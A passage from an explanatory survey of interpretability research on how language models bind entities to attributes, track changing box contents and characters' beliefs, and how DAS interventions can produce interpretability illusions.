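Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model should answer "Ann". To do this, it has to keep track of which person goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. The words alone don't determine the answer, because "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contains the same words but makes the answer "Pete". A model can add six months to August using facts it learned in training, but the pairing of Ann and pie exists only in this prompt, so the model has to represent it in its activations rather than its weights.

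By 2024, researchers had settled on a causal model of this task in which the network works out that "pie" is in the second pair and returns the second person. Someone writing a causal model without testing it would probably suggest that the network looks for "pie" and returns the person next to it. The position-based model did well in swaps on lists of two or three pairs, but on longer lists it described only one of three methods that language models combine.

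### Tags that mark each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. In their main task, a text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and a question then asks which city one of them lives in. On their hypothesis, the activations at "Alice" and "France" carry tag 0, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country whose tag matches Bob's and then recall its capital.

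They also proposed that the tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word. For an entity e (here a person) and an attribute a (here a country) in pair k, the activations are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the person and the country, whichever pair they are in. The tags b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend only on the pair's number, k. The two tags for a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model matches them to each other.

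The hypothesis makes two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt tested on LLaMA-30B. The first is factorizability: the activations above a word should contain nothing that affects the answer except the word and its tag. Suppose a source text about other people mentions Italy as its first country. Replacing the activations above "France" with those above "Italy" should make the model answer as if Alice lived in the capital of Italy, without changing its answer about Bob. The model's probabilities changed as predicted. If the activations above "Italy" had stored the name of the person linked to Italy in the source text instead of a tag, the model could not have matched them to Alice.

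The second prediction is position independence, meaning that the model matches tags regardless of where the words are in the text. LLaMA applies position information again in every layer, so an experimenter can make a token's activations appear to come from a different position. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob made almost no difference. Moving the countries had a small effect, since a country that appeared later became a more likely answer to questions about either person. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later words and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

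### Exchanging the tags

A more direct test changes the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags, b_A(1) − b_A(0), by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second. If the additive formula is right, this swaps the countries' tags, and the model should answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. Swapping the people's tags should have the same effect. Swapping both should restore the original answers, because Alice and France would again have matching tags. The table shows accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it fits the original text.

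| Question about | No change | Countries' tags exchanged | People's tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy after the edit was near zero, which means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the edit had only damaged the model's record of the pairs, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher.

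The tags also work across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from capitals-task texts with three pairs, accuracy fell to about chance (0.33). Adding back tags from the same task raised it to 0.88. Tags from a task about people's favourite foods raised it to 0.80, and tags from one about coloured shapes to 0.71. Exchanging tags worked better in larger models, in both the LLaMA and Pythia model families.

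LLaMA-13B can also use tags that it would not normally produce. Sums and differences of existing tags worked as new tags when the tags of the two pairs were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together. A model that has to fit many tags into this space might therefore confuse neighbouring pairs. Testing this would require texts with more than two pairs.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model does not use tags. They had Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, classify film reviews by choosing a lettered option. One prompt listed the options as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". Copying only the activations at the end of each word and the space after it from one prompt to the other switched the letters almost completely. If the model used tags, this should have changed nothing, because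 each word has the same place in both lists and would have the same tag. The activations at each option therefore seem to contain its letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

### What the tag records

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a tag mainly records the order in which the text mentions the pairs. This is compatible with the earlier finding of position independence, because moving Alice's activations to a later place in the text does not change the tag inside them, which still marks her as the first person.

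Dai and colleagues used texts that place seven objects in seven boxes. One begins with coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, they found a direction along which the boxes line up in order of mention. They then moved the activations at "Z" in the question along this direction in equal steps. The model answered "coffee" without the edit, and "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat" after one to six steps. These answers follow the order in the text, except that "map" appears twice and "coat", the fourth object, is missing. They explain that each box corresponds to a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or skip one.

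To check that the direction does not just count tokens, they put varying amounts of filler text before the list. This changed each box's position in the text but not the order of the boxes. Values along the direction tracked the order closely and were almost uncorrelated with the amount of filler. The values also tracked order in texts that mentioned objects and boxes without placing any object in a box. The direction therefore seems to encode order whether or not there is anything to bind, and the model uses that order to match pairs.

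These results supported the causal model in which the network stores the pair's number and uses it to return the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), which studies boxes whose contents change, still describes an order tag as how models typically look back to the answer.

### Three ways to retrieve the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that this evidence came from settings that were too easy. The swaps that supported the causal model best had used two or three pairs, and it had predicted behaviour less well with seven. They compared three causal models, each with a single intermediate variable. For the question "Who loves pie?", the mechanisms are:

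- **Positional:** the network stores the number of the pair that contains "pie", which is 2, and returns the person in that pair.
- **Lexical:** the network stores the word "pie" and returns the person in the pair that contains it.
- **Reflexive:** the network stores a pointer to the answer, "Ann", and returns "Ann" if the word is in the text.

The lexical mechanism is more intuitive than the reflexive one, but the reflexive one works around a limit of transformers, which read from left to right. The activations above "Ann" cannot contain anything about "pie", which comes later, so the network could not find her by searching for a person whose activations contain information about "pie". But the activations above "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann". When the question mentions "pie", the network can retrieve this pointer and use it to find her.

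On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore constructed pairs of inputs for which each mechanism would produce a different answer after an activation is copied from one input to the other. In the base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the final token's whole activation vector from the source into the base at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

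| If the vector holds | Value on the source | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the pair (positional) | 2 | jam |
| The word in the question (lexical) | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (reflexive) | pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | tea |

One ambiguity remains. The source's correct answer is also "pie", so a vector that held the finished answer could be mistaken for a reflexive pointer. To tell them apart, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which does not appear in the base. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the base. The model did not output "cod". It did when the researchers made the same swap one layer later, so it can name a food that is missing from the text. This is good evidence that the earlier layer holds a pointer.

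Another experiment used texts about objects in boxes to test where the lexical and reflexive signals come from. The researchers blocked the word in the question from using information from its earlier occurrence in the list and from the token right after that occurrence. When the answer came before this word in its pair, which meant the model needed a pointer, accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came after it, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the word in the question could not use information from any of the objects or boxes in the list. These results fit the two definitions, because a lexical search needs only the word itself, while the pointer has to come from the list.

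### What happens in a list of twenty

The researchers then used lists of 20 groups, most with three members, such as John, rock music and the piano in "John performed rock music on the piano". In the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle.

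In the middle of the list, the other mechanisms had more influence. The model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first member of a group, such as the person, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when it was the last, such as the instrument. It used both for the middle member. This pattern is expected from a network that processes text from left to right.

Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism picked out. If the source pointed to the ninth group, for instance, the model might answer from the eighth or tenth. The model seems to represent position precisely for the first and last groups but only roughly for those in between. Probes likewise identified the first and last groups easily from the activations but often confused the middle ones.

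The earlier experiments could hardly have detected this because their lists had only two pairs, and so no middle positions where the positional mechanism could fail.

A longer list also makes the text longer, which might have caused the blurring. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the blurring depended mainly on the number of groups.

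The blurring need not lead to mistakes, because the mechanisms agree in ordinary use. The swaps deliberately made them point to different groups. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same group as one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer from that group.

### A causal model that combines all three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms into one causal model that predicts how likely the network is to answer from each group. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point after a swap. The score for group i is

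Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also adds to the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width is σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ, where n is the number of groups, so the curve can be wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on the group's position. For example, if i_P = 6, i_L = 10 and i_R = 14, the scores have a broad hump around group 6 and sharp spikes at groups 10 and 14. The causal model then converts the scores into probabilities.

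With 20 groups, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each and averaged the network's probabilities. They fitted the weights and the curve to 70% of the combinations and used half of the rest for the final test. They measured success by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on texts about musicians.

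| Causal model | Asked for the person | Asked for the genre | Asked for the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
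| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model averages 0.95. The older causal model, which puts all its probability on one exact group, averages 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two are about equal.

The older model's low score understates the importance of order of mention. Because that model predicts only one group, it scores badly whenever the network's answers are spread over several. When the prediction is a bell curve over groups instead, the positional mechanism alone scores about 0.76 on average. The older model therefore left out two mechanisms and also treated an imprecise signal as exact.

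The score of 0.95 measures how well the causal model predicts the mix of answers over many prompts, because the network's probabilities are averages over 150 swaps. The causal model could be less accurate for any single prompt. The bell curve describes how the positional signal blurs but does not explain why. The formula also leaves out some ways the mechanisms influence one another. For instance, a lexical signal is stronger when it points close to the positional one and weaker when it points close to the reflexive one.

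### Other models, tasks and longer texts

The swap results followed the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine on two tasks, and two of them on all ten tasks, which range from laboratory experiments to entries in a Python dictionary. The positional mechanism was stronger in the larger Qwen models. Varying the wording from group to group made little difference. The evidence for the combined formula is narrower. The researchers report fitting it to only two of the smaller models, on two tasks each.

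Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups, such as "this is a known fact". In Gemma-2-2B, the results changed little as the text grew to ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one became slightly more influential but less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

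*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found two of the mechanisms by a different method. The researchers studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head compares a vector from the current token, called a query, with a vector from each earlier token, called a key, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. In texts with nine objects in nine boxes, the researchers looked for the parts of the query and key vectors that match when a box has the right place in the order, and the parts that match when it contains the right object.

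In Llama-3.1-8B, order occupied two or three dimensions of these vectors, and the object's identity occupied nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of a head's attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both parts moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. A single head can therefore use positional and lexical information together. Some of the attention remained unexplained, and the experiment did not test for reflexive pointers.

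### Several facts about each entity

One number per group is not enough when a text gives several facts about the same person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses texts that give each person's birthplace and current home. If Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, then Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation.

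In the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the city names formed a rough grid, with the person's number along one direction and the relation's number along the other. Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as which city goes with Jose as Perm goes with Sean. They moved the activations at "Berlin" to different points on the grid. The model favoured "Berlin" most strongly when these activations were in the cell for the second person and second relation, and less strongly the further they were from the cell's centre. Disturbing the activations along the two grid directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

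The researchers could also change which fact the model retrieved by shifting the activations above the example city in the question from one relation to the next. The original answer became less likely, and the answer for the next relation became more likely. This extends the positional mechanism from a list to a table. The experiments did not compare the table mechanism with lexical or reflexive signals, so they don't show how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

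### How binding develops during training

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a small transformer through its training. Its task was to read programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and then give the value of one variable. Finding z takes three steps here, and the programs required up to four. They also contained irrelevant assignments. The network went through three phases:

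1. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the network had learned to answer with the number on the first or second line. This often works, since long chains tend to start early in a program.
3. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99%, regardless of how many steps were needed or where the answer was.

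Wu and colleagues made source programs that differed from the originals only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied activations from these programs at one token and layer at a time, and checked whether the network output the new number. In most programs, the number moved along the chain of assignments from variable to variable. But when the answer was on the first line and two or more steps away, the number went straight to the final token in an early layer. The network had kept its shortcut from the second phase when it learned the general method. A causal model that only follows the chain would give the right answer for nearly every program but would be wrong about how the network handles some of them.

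In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked which conditions lead a network to learn binding IDs. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so a network could not memorise the pairs.

To test whether a network used tags, researchers averaged its activations at the final token over many questions about the first entity-attribute pair, and separately over many questions about the second. On a new question, they subtracted one average from the activations at the final token and added the other. The "flip rate" is the share of questions for which the network then gave the other entity's attribute. The test used entities that had not contributed to the averages, so a high flip rate means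 that the tag also works for new entities.

The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, any of which could be an entity or an attribute, it was 100%. It fell to 44% when every token had only one of these roles during training. With a vocabulary of five tokens it was 23%, and with every larger vocabulary tested it was close to 100%. A plausible explanation is that a network can learn shortcuts about particular words when there are few of them or when each has a fixed role. When any word can appear anywhere, only a method that doesn't depend on which words appear will work.

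In a related task, Li and Webb found that a network with a small vocabulary can switch methods late in training. The network had to recognise whether three tokens followed the pattern ABA or ABB and complete a new sequence with the same pattern. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it became accurate while its flip rate was still 0%, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller network took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

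The network's design mattered less than the data. A plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. This result is less specific than the one for transformers, because a plain network has no separate vector for each token and the edit changes its entire hidden state. Every sequence in the binding task had only two pairs, so a positional tag never had to distinguish groups in the middle of a list. The conditions under which a network learns to add lexical and reflexive retrieval are still unknown.

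## Whether language models track changing states and characters' beliefs

The pairs in the texts about who loves pie never change, but most stories describe situations that do. If a character puts a watch in a box and later takes it out, a reader could keep a mental picture of the box and update it with every sentence. A language model could do the same, or it could wait for a question and then work out the answer from the relevant sentences. Waiting is possible because a transformer can still use the activations at earlier tokens.

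People also make mistakes when tracking changing states. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave 48 people short stories in which characters move objects around, with up to 40 seconds to read each one. When asked where an object ended up, people answered 75% of open questions correctly. Their accuracy fell from 87% for one object that does not move to 65% for three objects moving among three places. Two language models with about 70 billion parameters stayed near 100% throughout. These scores show that the models can do the task, but they don't show how the models do it.

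### Boxes whose contents change

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examines the models' internals. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists operations, such as putting a watch into Box 1, removing a jar from Box 2 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", or the same phrase with another box number, and the model has to name the contents.

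If a model tracks the contents of every box as it reads, its activations at the final word should encode the location of every object. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box it was in, if any. With eight options, chance accuracy is about 0.12. A second set of probes predicted only whether each object was in the queried box, where chance is 0.5. In CodeLlama-13B, for objects mentioned in the text, the first set's accuracy stayed below 0.3 in every layer, while the second's reached nearly 0.9. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that the models don't track every box as they read, and instead gather the relevant information once the text specifies which box is queried.

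The 0.9 accuracy overstates how well the probes identify a box's contents, because most of the objects in a text are not in the queried box and a probe that always answered "no" would score well above 0.5. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of their "yes" answers were right. The researchers also trained probes on the box numbers inside the operation sentences, where a model that updates as it reads could store a box's new contents. Accuracy there was almost the same, at 88%, but these probes found only 29% of the objects and only 13% of their "yes" answers were right, so the evidence still favours late assembly.

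A model might also apply the operations only after it reaches the question, one after another across its layers. A box's earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. The researchers found no such order, so the models seem to combine the operations in parallel.

### What a failed probe can establish

A failed probe rules out only one kind of encoding in one location. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT even though the model did represent the board. The probes for the whole world state here read a single vector, so they would miss a representation spread over many tokens. The probes on the box numbers partly address this, but only for linear encodings in the last layer.

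The models also have to be good at the task. The researchers ran the probes without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box at most 29% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on the number of operations. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B was right between 57% and 91% of the time. A model that usually fails may lack a running record of the boxes' contents that a more successful model has.

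A more powerful decoder can mislead in the other direction. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence identified the objects' locations with 42.0% accuracy. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1%, or 97.3% when it could use only the story so far. It reads where each person is and who holds each object from the activations, but the decoder itself carries this information from sentence to sentence and applies the rule that a held object is wherever its holder is.

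When Liu kept the rule but had the decoder read each sentence separately, accuracy was only 46.2%, so most of the improvement came from the decoder's own memory. The activations seem to record what has just happened, such as Mary going to the garden, while the decoder tracks the objects, so the decoder's high score is not evidence that Qwen tracks them.

### Removing an object from every box at once

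To find out how a model handles removal, the researchers in the box study trained probes on the operation sentences to detect whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it or had never been there. The probes could detect removal at both the object's name and the box number. The researchers then erased this information from one place at a time. Erasing it at the object's name, in early layers, made CodeLlama-13B name the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect, although the probes had been more accurate there.

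The model therefore marks the object with what the researchers call a "remove tag". The tag makes the object a less likely answer whichever box the text asks about. This shortcut works in the original test because each object is in only one box, so removing it from every box gives the right answer. The researchers wrote 300 examples of each of three new kinds of text in which the shortcut should cause mistakes. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

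| Text | Question about | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects for other reasons, so the repairs are better evidence than the error rates. In the first two kinds of text, erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures, depending on the model and the text. In the third kind, it worked only 24% of the time for CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B rarely failed on these texts, so it must have some way of overriding the tag when an object returns.

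### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different operation. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the items in R and S and asks what R contains. A model could update its record of the boxes, linking R to the sock as soon as it reads about the swap. Or it could keep the original pairs and, when asked about R, look up the item originally paired with S.

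Their results from Gemma-2-9B support the second account. Information about the sock travelled straight from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. If the model had rewritten the pairs, information about the sock should have passed through that sentence too. Oh and Demberg then identified 38 of the model's 672 attention heads that account for most of its accuracy. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, the model picked the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when they kept random sets of 38 heads instead.

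One group of these heads selects a place in the original list. Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was the first object in its list. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the base prompt, by 6.79. In a control, the same kind of copying raised the score of the source prompt's own answer by only 0.26. The heads therefore carry a location, not the object itself. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in a larger Gemma model and two Llama models, although the Llama models seem to store the order information mainly at the earlier tokens rather than in the final token's query.

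Oh and Demberg say that their results agree with the box study, but one result complicates the idea that the model works out what is in the boxes only when it reaches the question. Replacing the activations at the full stop after the swap sentence, before any question, shifted the later answer. The shift affected only one box, although a swap changes two, and it was weaker than the effect of replacing activations at the end of the prompt. The model therefore seems to store some information about the swap immediately without fully updating its representation of the boxes. Remove tags are consistent with this, since they form within the operation sentence and probes did not find them accumulating in later sentences.

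The two studies differ more on what the notes contain. A remove tag does not depend on the box, whereas answering correctly after a swap requires information about particular boxes. Models may handle removals and swaps differently. But Oh and Demberg did not test removal, and they used different models, which could also explain the difference.

### Stories about what characters believe

A story can also require a reader to track what each character knows. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of such stories called CausalToM. "ToM" stands for "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt states that characters know only what they have done or seen. When asked what Bob believes each container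 holds, a model should answer "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of these questions correctly.

Nobody in these stories refills a container, so a character either has a true belief about its contents or no belief about them. This makes the stories an easier test than the classic one in psychology, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away and Sally still expects to find it where she left it.

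Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers using "lookbacks". A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other. The model copies the same piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the *address*, sits next to the *payload*, which is the information the model will need. The copy at the later token is the *pointer*. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the later token.

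Their causal model uses two lookbacks in a row. For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, it works as follows:

1. Number the characters, containers and drinks in order of mention. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number 1, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2. These numbers are called ordering IDs, and they are the order tags from research on binding.
2. At each drink, store the numbers of its character and container as an address, with the drink's own number as the payload. The address at "coffee" is (2, 2).
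3. Build the pointer (2, 2) from "Carla" and "cup" in the question. It matches the address at "coffee", so fetch the payload, which is the number 2.
4. Use this number as a new pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

A question about Bob and the cup gives the pointer (1, 2), which matches neither address, so the answer should be "unknown". However, the published causal model has no step that produces this word.

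### A drink that answers neither story

Steps 3 and 4 imply that the final token holds the number of the correct drink before it holds the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of stories. For example, in the base story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the source story, Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question in both is what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answer is "coffee" in the base and "tea" in the source. They copied the activations above the final token from the source into the base.

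| What the final token holds | Value on the source | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the drink (pointer) | 1 | beer |
| The drink itself (payload) | tea | tea |
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | coffee |

Copying the activations at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer", which is correct for neither story. Copying them after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56. Copying only a selected subspace gave the same results as copying the whole vector.

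Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all built from templates and answered correctly by the model. With 80 successes out of 80, the true rate for stories of this kind is very likely above 95%. Because each base story mentions only two drinks, the experiments cannot distinguish a prediction of "the first drink" from a prediction of "the other drink". Prakash and colleagues also ran the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, containers and drinks, and report the same mechanism.

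In another test, the researchers replaced the activations above the characters and containers with those from a story that mentions them in the opposite order. According to the causal model, this changes the address and the pointer together, so they still match and the answer should stay the same, which it did. When the researchers also held the activations above the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer switched to the other drink. Replacing activations that had no influence would have left the answer unchanged in both cases.

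The main experiments showed the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, again with 80 samples each. To save computing time, the researchers swapped only whole vectors in these models. They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs. The pointer and the answer appeared at nearly the same layers as before but in clearly different subspaces, so the causal model carried over to the new stories but needed a different alignment map.

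### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes his belief about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback to account for this change, with a "visibility ID" as its pointer and address. They took activations from a source story in which the character could see the other character and inserted them into a base story in which he could not.

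Replacing the activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31, and replacing both sets worked from layer 10 onwards. The researchers attribute the gap between layers 24 and 31 to a mismatch between the pointer and the address when only one set is changed. But the same gap would appear if the information moved from one place to the other over several layers, so this evidence is weaker than the unexpected output "beer". The payload's contents are also uncertain, though the researchers suspect that it is the ordering ID of the character being watched. None of the three models could reliably handle visibility with three characters.

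### Whether the variable is really a belief

Nothing in the causal model for CausalToM is specific to beliefs. It would work equally well if the question were which drink Carla poured. Experiments in which belief and reality conflict can show whether a language model processes beliefs differently from facts.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) applied DAS to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from three families, using texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. A subspace trained to control the answer about Anna's belief was about 90% as effective at controlling the answer about reality, so it stores a colour without marking whether that colour is believed or real. Yet in one of the models, a probe on the activations at the colour word could tell belief from reality perfectly. This is another case in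 which information can be read at a token but the variable found there does not use it.

The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question, in a separate subspace. Steele and colleagues copied the contents of this subspace from a text about someone's belief about a different object with a different colour. In every test, the answer changed from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, never to the other object's colour. When they removed the subspace from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, so the model relies on it.

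Even this choice may not rely on a mechanism specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in the CausalToM study, and found attention heads that respond when a character's belief is out of date. Largely the same heads respond to a photograph taken before the scene changed, and to a copy of a Python list made before the original changed.

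Sahin and colleagues measured how these heads' outputs differ between outdated and up-to-date cases, then added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The difference measured on photographs moved the answers 111% as far as the one measured on beliefs, and the difference measured on Python code moved them 75% as far. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, as low as 23% from code to photographs. The variable they found is better described as "this record no longer matches the world", though they caution that the model may also have parts specific to beliefs.

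### How the human hypotheses fared

The causal model that succeeded in the belief study has four steps, and its variables are order numbers and pointers. Few people would have named these variables before researchers found order tags in simpler tasks. Someone guessing would probably have proposed a list of what each character believes instead, and for the box study a table of boxes and their contents, which did badly there.

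The evidence for lookbacks is stronger than the evidence against the table, because swaps changed the answer as lookbacks predicted. The case against the table rests largely on probes that failed. The two results are still consistent, since in both the model marks words as it reads and combines the marks when the question arrives. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is useful because the model cannot predict which question will follow, so it stores information where it can find it later instead of preparing an answer to every possible question.

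The lookback model may also need additions. The stories used to test it have two or three characters, probably too few to reveal the lexical and reflexive retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in longer lists. Running the third-drink test on a story with twenty characters would show whether belief tracking also relies on these kinds of retrieval.

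## Interventions that give the right output by the wrong route

Setting the difference h2 − h3 to 9 in Network B produced the output that the causal model predicted, even though the network never uses x + y as an intermediate result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that something similar can happen in language models with DAS, which learns what directions to swap based on the outputs the swaps produce. Swapping along the learned direction works through a path that is inactive in ordinary runs, even though the direction appears to be where the network stores a concept. They call this an interpretability illusion.

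### The illusion in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates, c and d. The coordinate c is 1 if a sentence mentions Mary before John and −1 if it mentions John first, but no later part of the network uses it. The coordinate d is 0 on every input, but setting it to 1 would change the network's answer. Makelov and colleagues call c "disconnected" and d "dormant".

The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). The table shows four possible swaps.

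| What the swap replaces | Base after the swap | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| c alone | (1, 0) | None |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | None |
| The value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | Changes |

Along the diagonal, the base has a value of −0.71 and the source has 0.71. To raise the base's value by 1.41, the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1). The swap therefore uses a difference in c, which doesn't affect the output, to change d, which does. DAS would favour this direction because swapping along it gives the predicted output.

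The example suggests two checks. The first removes the disconnected part of the learned direction and swaps along what remains. The second swaps the component's whole activation vector. A real direction's effect should persist in both checks, but in this example the effect disappears in both.

### Who gets the milk?

Makelov and colleagues applied these checks to a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that in GPT-2 Small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

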